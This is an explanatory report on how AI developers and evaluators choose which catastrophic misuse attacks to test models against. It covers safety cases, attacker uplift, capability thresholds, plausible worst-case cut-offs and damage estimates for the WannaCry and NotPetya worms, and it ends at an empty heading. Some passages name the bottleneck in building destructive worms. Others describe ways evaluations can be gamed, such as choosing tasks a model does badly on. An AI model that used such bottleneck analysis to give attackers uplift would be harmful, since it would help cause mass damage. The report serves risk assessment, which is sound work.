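# Choosing Which Catastrophic Misuse Attacks to Test AI Models Against: Plausible Worst Cases and Attacker Uplift

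## Misuse evaluations and the decisions they serve

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help a person or group cause deliberate harm. Developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these evaluations on their most capable models, usually before release, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run them too. They focus on large-scale harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that shuts down essential services. Because evaluators can't stage such attacks, they give the model smaller, safe tasks and infer from its performance what an attacker could do with it.

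Evaluators can test a model against only a few of the attacks that someone might attempt, so they have to choose. One way is to set aside the attacks they judge too unlikely, take the most harmful one left (the plausible worst case), and treat its consequences as an upper bound on those of the other remaining attacks. How well this works depends on the decision the test result will be used to make.

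### From outcome to test score

The test comes near the end of a chain of reasoning. Evaluators first name a harmful outcome. They then describe an attack scenario that would cause it, including who attempts the attack, by what route, against what target and with what result. Next they identify the bottleneck, the step that stops most actors who would attempt the attack, and design a proxy task that requires the same skill but is safe to run. The model's score on that task then informs the decision to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

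*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out most of this chain for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk from a system is acceptable; operators of nuclear plants and railways write them. The template's argument is based on inability, meaning that the model could not do the harmful thing even if its developer removed every safeguard.

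The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper leaves "unacceptable" as a qualitative judgement, arguing that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for these models. It places a set of attack scenarios under this claim, each with a threat actor, a route and a target. A threat actor is the person, group or state assumed to attempt the attack, with its skills, money and access. In the worked example, the actor is a "technical non-expert", the route is finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the target is critical national infrastructure.

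Many people in AI risk work would call this a threat model, but the term can mislead readers from computer security. Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that a threat model in that field typically describes the adversaries, attack paths and defences relevant to a given target. They use the term for an account of how an AI capability might lead to harm, with an estimate of the harm's size or probability. A security team starts from the system it has to protect, whereas an AI developer starts from a capability that could be used against almost any target.

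The template has no separate step for identifying the bottleneck, but choosing a proxy task requires knowing it, since there is little point in testing a skill that the attacker already has. Halstead and Righetti looked for the bottleneck in building data-destroying worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. They conclude that developing "elite exploits" (attack code that needs no action by the victim and works against widely used software) is much harder than everything else in building such a worm. Part of their evidence is that after exploits of this quality developed by the US National Security Agency were leaked in April 2017, two highly destructive worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, used them within two months.

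Halstead and Righetti think attacks on infrastructure are limited by a much broader set of capabilities, which affects how to read the template's example. If a model cannot help the non-expert with a step that the attack requires, the attack stays blocked, whatever else the model can do. A test of one hard and necessary step can therefore support a claim that the model cannot enable the attack. But a good score on that test is only weak evidence that the attack has become feasible, because several other obstacles may remain.

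Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks. In these exercises, the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set covers discovering flaws and another covers exploiting them. Grading is easy because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. Deciding what score should cause concern is harder, and requires a baseline of what the same actor could do without the model, using other available tools. Evaluators might measure how technical non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices perform on the challenges with only internet search. Uplift is the increase in an actor's ability to carry out an attack due to the AI model. In the template, uplift is a jump between tiers, so the claim of inability fails if a non-expert with the model reaches the apprentice level.

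In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks while conversing with the model. In an automated evaluation, the model works on the tasks as an agent, alone or with some hints. Goemans and colleagues want automated evaluations too, because a technically skilled attacker could do better by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

In either case the result depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting the model's best performance. A low score after careless prompting mostly reflects how the evaluators ran the test. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers, but for sophisticated ones they ask for tools, further training on relevant data and repeated improvement until the gains tail off. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, calls for testing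 at the most capable settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best supporting software available. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

A low score supports the claim directly above it in the template, which supports the next, up to the top-level claim. Each step depends on an assumption, and Goemans and colleagues describe how these could fail. A developer under commercial pressure may pick tasks that its model does badly on. Participants in an experiment may lack a real attacker's motivation. Any list of attacks will also miss wholly new kinds, for which they propose only monitoring after release. They present the template as a proof of concept and report no results from a real model in it.

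### The decision at the end

To keep the decision from being improvised, developers fix capability thresholds: levels of model ability, set in advance, at which they must add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which had such thresholds. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

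OpenAI uses two levels. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at "Critical" creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well, and for cyber capabilities it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are adequate for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

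Companies set their cyber thresholds at different points in the chain from model capability to harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) observes that OpenAI's thresholds concern what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's concerns the additional harm to expect from attackers who have it. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold.

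OpenAI has recently had to make such decisions. In April 2025 it wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In that case, crossing the threshold led OpenAI to restrict who could use the model. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

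Once a model has a dangerous capability, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that capability, and has to argue that its safeguards will hold. Safety cases remain relevant after this change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

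### What counts as catastrophic

The size of the outcome at the head of the chain must be specified, and published figures differ widely. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines a catastrophic risk as one of materially contributing to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. Anterola and colleagues report the same figures for New York's RAISE Act and note that the Californian sum refers to property damage from a single incident. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds.

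OpenAI sets a much higher bar for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it handles lesser harms by other means and chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

That definition comes from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, which appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems under development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level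 in September, apparently before the new version was published.

The gap between the two thresholds affects which attacks are worth testing. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya did about $10 billion of economic damage, and that a worst-case version of NotPetya or WannaCry could plausibly have done about $100 billion. The NotPetya estimate is ten times California's threshold, although much of the loss was business disruption, which may not count as property damage under the statute. Even the worst-case estimate is below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. A developer could therefore leave such worms out if it tests only for OpenAI's severe harm, but would have trouble justifying that under California's definition.

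### Why evaluators have to choose

Halstead and Righetti sort cyber scenarios by type of attack, enabling capability, threat actor and outcome, so the number of possible scenarios grows quickly. In describing their study's scope, they give seven types of attack and ten capabilities as examples. They use five levels of threat actor, adapted from a scale that Nevo and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. Their figures for the number of actors are rough and come from their own small survey.

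| Level | Largest operation the actor can mount | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100–1,000 |
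| 4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year, up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

In cybersecurity alone, seven types of attack, ten capabilities and five levels of actor make 350 combinations, without counting different targets. Many of these make no sense, such as hobbyists conducting state espionage, but biological and chemical weapons would need their own lists. Some selection also happens at the level of whole fields. For example, OpenAI does not set thresholds for nuclear weapons, partly because it cannot fully study their development outside a classified setting.

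Serious tests are also slow and costly. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers and reserves what it calls "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work with outside experts, for cases where it wants more evidence. Goemans and colleagues call human uplift experiments expensive and methodologically challenging. Halstead and Righetti define a dangerous level of help with elite exploits using a hypothetical study in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers succeed after three months of full-time work with the model. With forty participants, that study would take ten person-years of work, not counting a comparison group.

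Models change in the time it takes to analyse a single scenario on paper. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and practised forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach that dangerous level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. By the time their report appeared, Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos, and they found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of that strength, without safeguards, would already have reached that level.

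Goemans and colleagues' way of shortening the list is to test at least the "easiest" scenarios, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. If a model cannot help with those, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. While models fail the easy tests, developers can skip the harder ones. Once a model passes, its developer learns very little from the easy tests about how much harm the harder attacks could do, or which of them to examine next. Both also depend on the attacker, since help that transforms what a hobbyist can do may add nothing to a state's abilities. The developer therefore has to choose both the attack and the attacker to assume.

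## What a plausible worst case is

A plausible worst case is the worst scenario left after evaluators exclude those they judge too unlikely. The worst conceivable case has no natural limit, since someone can always add a second target or another stroke of luck. "Worst cases can always be worse," the sociologist Lee Clarke said in *An Interview with Lee Clarke*. He recalled that he had expected Hurricane Katrina to be worse than it was. The worst-case scenarios had the Mississippi River flooding New Orleans, but only Lake Pontchartrain spilled into the city.

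The most likely case is usually much milder than the plausible worst case, because small or failed attacks are more common than large successful ones. An analyst calculates the average case by multiplying the harm of each scenario by its probability and adding the results. The total may not match the harm from any attack that anyone would carry out.

### The reasonable worst-case scenario in the UK

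The British government plans for emergencies using scenarios of this kind. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Each of its 95 entries, which range from floods and power cuts to terrorism and cyberattacks, has a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The aim is to prepare in proportion to the danger. Without a common rule, the assessment might compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, according to official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

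Assessors estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. The period is two years for malicious risks and five years for all others, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. They place the estimate in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. A second scale rates the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Because the periods differ, the same band implies a higher yearly chance for malicious risks than for others. If the chance is the same every year, the 5–25% band means about 3–13% a year for malicious risks and about 1–6% a year for others.

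The pandemic entry concerns an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. The UK Government rates its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%. It also warns that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower, so a pandemic could be worse than this scenario. In the 2023 edition, which had more detail, the Cabinet Office assumed that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care and 2.5% would die. If half the population fell ill, slightly more than 1% of the population would die at that rate.

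A worst-case scenario can be severe enough but describe the wrong kind of event. In earlier editions, the pandemic scenario assumed an influenza-like illness, as the Cabinet Office acknowledged in 2023, but COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus. The government has since widened the scenario to cover any pathogen, known or unknown.

One of the malicious entries is a cyberattack on a water company that disrupts supply to a large population. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* rates its likelihood at 5–25% and its impact as "moderate", which allows for up to 200 deaths. A moderate event on the British scale could therefore count as catastrophic under California's law, where the threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries.

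According to the same article, the register describes a 5–25% chance as "highly unlikely". The government uses the same phrase for the extremes it excludes, yet the register includes both the water attack and the pandemic, which fall in this band. The scale also has a band for scenarios with a chance below 0.2%. The phrase therefore can't serve as a numerical cut-off, and someone has to decide for each risk which extremes to leave out.

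### The cut-off as a formula

The definition becomes exact once the cut-off is a number. Suppose that each scenario *s* would cause harm H(s) and has probability P(s) of happening within a fixed period. For a cut-off *a*, the plausible worst case has harm

W(a) = max { H(s) : P(s) ≥ a }.

W(a) is the largest harm among the scenarios whose probability is at least *a*. Lowering this cut-off can only add scenarios, so W(a) either rises or stays the same. At a cut-off of zero, every scenario qualifies and W(a) is the harm in the worst conceivable case.

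The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Attack | Deaths if it happens | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| B | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, A and B qualify and B is the plausible worst case. The formula excludes C, although C has the highest expected deaths (deaths multiplied by probability), with 10 of the 15.5 expected from all three attacks. In this example, the answer depends more on the cut-off than on what the evaluators know about B. They would prepare for A if they raised the cut-off to 1 in 100, and for C if they lowered it to 1 in 100,000.

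W(a) can also change sharply when an estimate changes slightly. If the evaluators decide that B's probability is 1 in 1,100 instead of 1 in 1,000, B drops out and W(a) falls from 5,000 deaths to 50, even though B's expected deaths fall only from 5 to about 4.5. Nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack to within ten per cent, so whether a scenario close to the cut-off is included can be arbitrary. Evaluators could show this sensitivity by reporting W(a) for several cut-offs.

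### What a single scenario hides

In January 2021 the UK government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method it had used in 2019. The Academy consulted more than 130 people and organisations that use or contribute to the assessment. Among other criticisms, its report *Building resilience* says that a single worst case can mask cumulative risk, because a scenario may have many variations with very different likelihoods and impacts.

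An AI model could make many more attacks possible without changing the plausible worst case. If a model made twenty unrelated attacks possible in the invented example, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each killing 4,000 people if it happened, the chance of at least one happening would be about 2%. Together they would add 80 expected deaths, more than five times the previous total. But W(a) at a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would still be 5,000, because B would still be the worst attack that qualifies.

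Whether a scenario qualifies also depends on how evaluators describe it. Suppose that B could strike any of ten cities with equal probability and that evaluators list each city separately. Each version then has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is below the cut-off, so B is excluded even though the danger is the same. The Royal Academy of Engineering notes that a sufficiently detailed scenario may be almost impossible in its exact form. One way to avoid this problem is to apply the cut-off to a level of harm instead of a scenario. Evaluators would estimate the largest number of deaths that the attacks, taken together, have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching, and splitting B into ten would not change that number.

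Published estimates for pandemics may show the effect of wording. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) also describes a worst plausible version of each threat it assesses. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that the agency puts the chance of a pandemic from influenza or a novel coronavirus above 25%, compared with 5–25% in the national register. The estimates may differ because the two bodies disagree about the danger or because they assessed different scenarios.

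The Academy recommended that the government develop a range of scenarios for each risk. It also advised basing priorities on impact and preparedness and giving less weight to likelihood, which is hard to assess for threats that change quickly. It proposed a chart that compares the impact of each risk with the country's preparedness for it. The government adopted many of these recommendations in its next assessment. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), a risk gets additional scenarios when these would have substantially different effects or need significantly different planning. The 2026 register still plots impact against likelihood, so the government followed the advice on scenarios more fully than the advice on likelihood.

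Banks have a more mathematical version of the same method. A stress test checks whether a bank could withstand a severe but plausible economic scenario. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) first defines a region of plausible values for the risk factors that affect a bank's investments, then searches that region for the point where the bank loses the most. This is the same optimisation as W(a), with the region in place of the cut-off and the loss in place of deaths. The paper also proposes a measure of plausibility that keeps the worst loss from depending on how many risk factors the analyst includes, a problem similar to the ten-cities one.

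*A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Central Bank, measures the plausibility of scenarios used to test banks. It uses a statistical model of the economy to calculate how far the normal pattern of shocks would have to shift to produce a scenario. A score of 0.5 means no shift, and a score near 1 means an extreme one. The scenario for the 2023 tests scored around 0.93 and the one for 2025 close to 0.90. Figueres and colleagues regard 0.8 as a sensible minimum for a scenario that is "severe, but plausible". The same score also measures severity, since very bad outcomes lie in the unlikely tail of the distribution, so even with good data supervisors have to choose how much plausibility to give up for a harder test.

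Bank supervisors can also search for more than one bad scenario. *Stress testing with multiple scenarios* (Aikman, Angotti and Budnik) looks across many plausible scenarios for those that could push individual banks towards their worst outcomes. This partly answers the Academy's objection to relying on one case. Misuse evaluators could do the same, but they have no long record of catastrophic attacks from which to estimate a distribution. Attackers may also choose an attack because nobody has prepared for it.

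### Who judges what is plausible

In the UK, the government department responsible for a risk writes the scenario and scores it, and panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government then review the scores. The same department usually also leads the planning and response. For malicious risks, the Cabinet Office said in 2023 that assessors judge likelihood by weighing attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Assessors combine the three into one percentage so that they can put terrorism and floods on the same chart.

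The evidence behind the percentage is much weaker for terrorism than for floods, even though the figure looks equally precise for both. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that confidence was greatest for risks with a long and reliable history and limited for malicious ones, where the situation changes very fast. Secrecy also makes outside review harder, because threat analysts can't always share their material with outside experts or with those who would respond to an attack. The Cabinet Office gives each score a confidence rating and shows the uncertainty as lines on the chart, but applying a yes-or-no cut-off to the scores discards that information.

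AI developers mostly judge for themselves which attack scenarios are plausible for their own models. For nuclear sites, a public authority specifies the attacker in a design basis threat, but California's SB 53 leaves developers to set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to release a model has a commercial reason to call a troublesome scenario implausible, and if the scenario is excluded, there is no failed test for anyone to notice. Outside reviewers would therefore need to see the rejected scenarios and the developer's reasons for rejecting them, as well as the test results.

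Where to set the cut-off is a question of how much risk to accept. Intelligence analysts might agree that attack C has a probability of 1 in 100,000, but they have no special authority on whether that is small enough to disregard when a million people could die.

### Judging plausibility before testing the model

A further difficulty is that past evidence is a weaker guide to AI misuse than to floods or recessions. According to guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, assessors should base scenarios on information such as intelligence reports, datasets and historical precedent. All of these describe what attackers could do with the tools they had at the time, but evaluators test a new AI model to find out whether it would let attackers do more. If they judge plausibility from the old evidence, they may exclude the attacks that the model would make possible.

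Suppose evaluators use the invented example to draw up their list and leave out C because its probability is only 1 in 100,000. The model then gives so much help that C becomes a hundred times more likely. At 1 in 1,000, C now meets the cut-off, so the plausible worst case rises from 5,000 deaths to a million. C's expected deaths rise from 10 to 1,000. The evaluators have no test that would reveal this because they chose their tests before the change.

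Using up-to-date probabilities doesn't remove the circularity. To know how likely C is once the model is available, evaluators need to know how much the model helps with C, which is what the test was meant to measure. They also can't adjust only for capability, because intent can change too. An attack that looks feasible may attract people who would never have considered it before. The UK Government already says that AI lowers the barrier to entry for cyberattacks and that it monitors how AI affects the risks in the register.

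Evaluators could lower the cut-off to allow for the help a model might give. If they think a model could make an attack up to a hundred times more likely, they would keep every scenario whose current probability is at least a hundredth of the usual cut-off. In the example, this lowers the cut-off to 1 in 100,000, which brings C back. But they have to guess the factor, and a cautious guess could leave them with more scenarios than they can test.

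I think the British method would have made it easy to miss a better way, because it combines intent, capability and vulnerability into one number.

Evaluators can ask why a scenario seems implausible. If the only obstacle is that attackers lack knowledge or skill, a model might supply what they lack, so the scenario should stay on the list until a test shows that the model can't. If the attack depends on materials that no likely attacker could obtain even with expert advice, evaluators have better grounds for excluding it. They need to judge only which obstacles a model could remove, not how probable the attack would be once the model is available.

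Some of those judgements will go out of date quickly. The forecasts in Halstead and Righetti's survey may have been out of date before they were published. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends reviewing each risk as often as its rate of change requires, not at a standard interval. For AI misuse, that would mean reviewing the list of excluded attacks with each substantially more capable model.

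Figueres and colleagues handle a similar problem in banking with two kinds of plausibility measure. The first compares a scenario with past crises. The second compares it with a forecast that accounts for current financial conditions, so a scenario's plausibility can change even when the record of past crises hasn't. Misuse evaluators need the second kind but have much less information to build it from.

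### The case for worst cases and the charge of neglecting probability

One response to such unreliable probabilities is to give them less weight. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) argues for more thinking that emphasises consequences over probabilities. He asks, for example, what would happen if terrorists seized four aircraft at once or the power grid went down for six months. He thinks the usual view, that worrying about such improbable events is irrational, equates reason with probability too readily.

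In the interview, Clarke makes the more moderate claim that "possibilistic" thinking should balance probabilistic thinking. Airline passengers know that crashes are extremely rare and that a serious mid-flight failure could be disastrous, and he finds it reasonable to consider both. People buy life insurance even though they probably won't die today. He adds that Chernobyl and the attacks of 11 September 2001 were each unlikely at any given time, and that nobody would now say we should have ignored them.

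The insurance example doesn't fully support Clarke's argument. Insurers set the price by the probability of death, and a buyer who ignored that probability could badly overpay. Buying insurance shows only that an unlikely loss can deserve attention, and how much it deserves still depends on how unlikely it is. Clarke also picked Chernobyl and 11 September with hindsight. A fair list would include disasters that people prepared for at great cost but that never came. Clarke's argument is stronger where nobody can estimate the probability well, as with new kinds of attack, and the Academy's advice to put less weight on likelihood supports it there.

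In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when a risk triggers strong emotions, people tend to disregard how unlikely it is. He cites experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic, and public reactions to abandoned waste dumps and anthrax. In one experiment on arsenic in drinking water, people who had read a vivid description of the cancer it causes would pay about as much to remove a risk as to remove one ten times larger. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) applies the idea to deliberate attacks and suggests that terrorists exploit this tendency, since they can cause fear out of proportion to the expected harm.

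This criticism only partly applies to a method with an explicit cut-off, because the method uses probability to decide which scenarios qualify. It could even be one of the institutional constraints Sunstein wants against policies based on unfounded fears. Above the cut-off, though, the method does neglect probability. Attack B would be the plausible worst case whether its chance were 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2. Below the cut-off, the method makes the opposite error and ignores Attack C, no matter how many people it could kill.

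Sunstein worries about both neglect and overreaction. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article for *The New Republic*, he observes that people are more likely to protect themselves when something focuses their attention on a bad outcome, so a vivid worst case can correct neglect as well as cause overreaction. His remedy for public fear, delegating decisions about risk to experts shielded from politics, has met more resistance than his diagnosis. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) criticise it in *Fear of Democracy*. Their criticism matters here because choosing the cut-off for a plausible worst case means deciding how much risk other people should bear.

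Probability neglect does more damage when a developer uses the worst case to decide whether to release a model than when evaluators use it only to choose a test. Evaluators who test for an improbable attack lose the time and money spent on that test, and the chance to test something else. If a developer withholds a model because of the same attack, everyone who would have used the model has to go without it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) warn in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures. A developer can therefore reasonably test for an attack without knowing how likely it is, but needs at least a rough idea of its probability before deciding how much to give up to prevent it.

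## Attacks that need skill or luck to succeed

Many attacks that could cause a catastrophe would probably fail. The attackers might make a mistake, their equipment might break, or someone might notice them in time. Evaluators can decide whether to test for such an attack by asking how much harm it would do if it went well for the attackers, without estimating its chance of success.

### The bounding argument

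Let M be the harm an attack does when everything goes the attackers' way. The argument has four steps:

1. The attack can't do more harm than M.
2. Evaluators can estimate M from the method and the target, without knowing how likely the attackers are to succeed.
3. If M is tolerable, evaluators can drop the attack, because a chance of failure only lowers the expected harm.
4. If M is intolerable, they have to test whether the model helps with the attack.

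A simple example is the theft from Bangladesh's central bank described in *Reimagining history*, a 2017 report by Gordon Woo, Trevor Maynard and Junaid Seria for the insurance market Lloyd's of London. In February 2016 hackers broke into the bank's computers and sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York orders to pay out $951 million. The New York bank paid $101 million before the word "Jupiter", part of a street address in one order, matched a name on a sanctions list and triggered a refusal. A spelling mistake in another order saved $20 million more.

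Evaluators can set an upper bound on this theft by assuming that the street address and the spelling mistake didn't stop any of the orders. The loss would then be $951 million, which is slightly below California's threshold of $1 billion and far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. Evaluators could therefore exclude a theft of this size from testing without knowing how often banks catch such orders, but they would also need a reason to think that thieves couldn't request much more.

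M has to include harm that the attackers don't want. The makers of NotPetya aimed it at Ukraine, but it cost companies elsewhere billions of dollars. Like any single worst case, M leaves out the total harm from many smaller attacks.

One objection is that almost every attack looks catastrophic if everything goes well for the attackers. A computer worm or a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so the size of the original attack doesn't limit the harm. If M is enormous for most attacks on the list, evaluators can exclude very few and still have too many to test.

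Defenders of the argument can reply that M is a first screen, not an estimate of risk. A large M means only that evaluators haven't yet found a reason to drop the attack, and they can find one later, for instance by showing that it depends on materials nobody could get. The screen also removes more than the objection suggests. In *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a journal on terrorism, Peter Bergen lists attacks in which a driver killed eight people in Manhattan in 2017 and another killed 14 in New Orleans in 2025. One truck can't harm thousands of people, so a developer using OpenAI's definition of severe harm could drop such attacks immediately, though one using California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries probably couldn't.

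I find this reply a convincing defence of the screen, but it leaves the list longest for biology and cybersecurity, where most testing takes place.

### Discounting for missing skill

An attack can fall short of M because the attackers lack skill or have bad luck. Evaluators shouldn't discount an attack for missing skill. As with Attack C in the earlier example, that would assume the model can't help attackers overcome their lack of skill, which is what the evaluators mean to test.

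Halstead and Righetti's estimates show how large this error could be. They think an individual professional hacker has practically no chance of developing an elite exploit within a year, but a 1–20% chance of being able to build a destructive worm if they already had the exploit. Since they count 10,000–100,000 such hackers, between 100 and 20,000 people could build the worm if they had the exploit. Without it, their present chance of success is close to zero, so a discount for missing skill would take the worm off the list of attacks to test.

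### Luck and repeated attempts

Bad luck is a weaker protection than it seems, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly fail if tried once. Ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success, and sixty give about 95%.

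If sixty different groups each try once, there is the same 95% chance that at least one succeeds, provided that their results are independent. A model could therefore make a catastrophe more likely by increasing the number of attackers, even if it didn't improve anyone's chance of success.

Attempts are not independent when they all fail for the same reason. Suppose one group in twenty has a member who can make the attack work every time, and the other nineteen can never succeed. A group picked at random has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, and the same 5% chance of succeeding at least once in sixty attempts. More generally, if attackers differ in ability, putting their average p into the formula overstates how much one attacker gains by repeating the attempt.

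An attempt can also change the chance that later ones succeed. A failed attack may warn the target or lead to an arrest, which lowers p or ends the series. Attackers may instead learn from their failures, which raises p and makes the formula's result too low. The formula works best for attempts that are cheap and secret and don't affect later ones. Rehearsing a cyberattack on a private copy of a network nearly meets these conditions, unlike releasing a weapon in a crowded place.

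### How much worse WannaCry and NotPetya could have been

WannaCry locked the files on about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours in May 2017. The worm checked whether a certain web address was live and didn't encrypt the computer's files if it was. A security researcher noticed the address and registered it for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti don't know why the attackers included this kill switch. They mention that the worm may have leaked before it was finished, or the attackers may have wanted some control over its spread.

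More careful attackers wouldn't have left such an easy way to stop the worm, and Halstead and Righetti expect future AI to help attackers avoid errors of this kind. But the victims were also lucky that someone found the address within hours. Luck also limited the damage from NotPetya a month later. It nearly wiped out all the data of the shipping company Maersk, but an important backup in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

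The damage from both worms is uncertain. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage, by extrapolating from its cost to English hospitals, and think $4 billion is possible. For NotPetya they rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion of direct losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion among businesses further down their supply chains. That total could be too low, because the study left out Ukrainian companies although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. It could also be too high, because the study counted lost sales that may have gone to competitors.

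To estimate worst-case versions of these worms, Halstead and Righetti made three rough extrapolations and compared them with scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019.

| Method | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours, with no kill switch or patch | $6 billion after two more hours, $3.9 trillion after thirteen | Nobody responds, and each infection costs the same |
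| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP, as a minister said it cost Ukraine | $408 billion | Nobody can verify the minister's figure |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, which cost $500 each to replace | $25 billion | Leaves out everything except replacement |
| Lloyd's scenarios for a worm that spreads by email | $85–193 billion | Someone at each company has to open a file |

The third estimate appears to contain an arithmetic error. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, which would cost $50 billion to replace at $500 each. Correcting it makes little difference to the conclusion, because Halstead and Righetti already treat this estimate as too low.

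They give two reasons for thinking the largest figures are too high. Defenders would disconnect and patch their machines as the worm spread, which makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. A company may also have to shut down once a tenth of its computers are infected, so infecting the other nine-tenths would add much less to the cost. Their "subjective guess" is that this makes even damage above $100 billion less plausible. In the mildest Lloyd's scenario, which they consider the closest to WannaCry, the worm encrypts about 30 million computers and causes $85 billion in losses. They settle on around $100 billion.

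That figure is a judgement based on four weak estimates, and it applies to 2017. Computers are better protected now, so a worm would have to be more complex to do as much damage. For a worm released today, Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10–150 billion.

*Reimagining History Counterfactual Risk Analysis* (2017), by the risk-modelling company RMS, suggests that WannaCry might have cost ten times as much if it had spread before Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Multiplying Halstead and Righetti's range for the actual damage by ten gives $10–40 billion. Their worst case is larger partly because it also removes the kill switch. M therefore depends on how many things the analyst assumes go right for the attackers.

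### Re-running past events with worse luck

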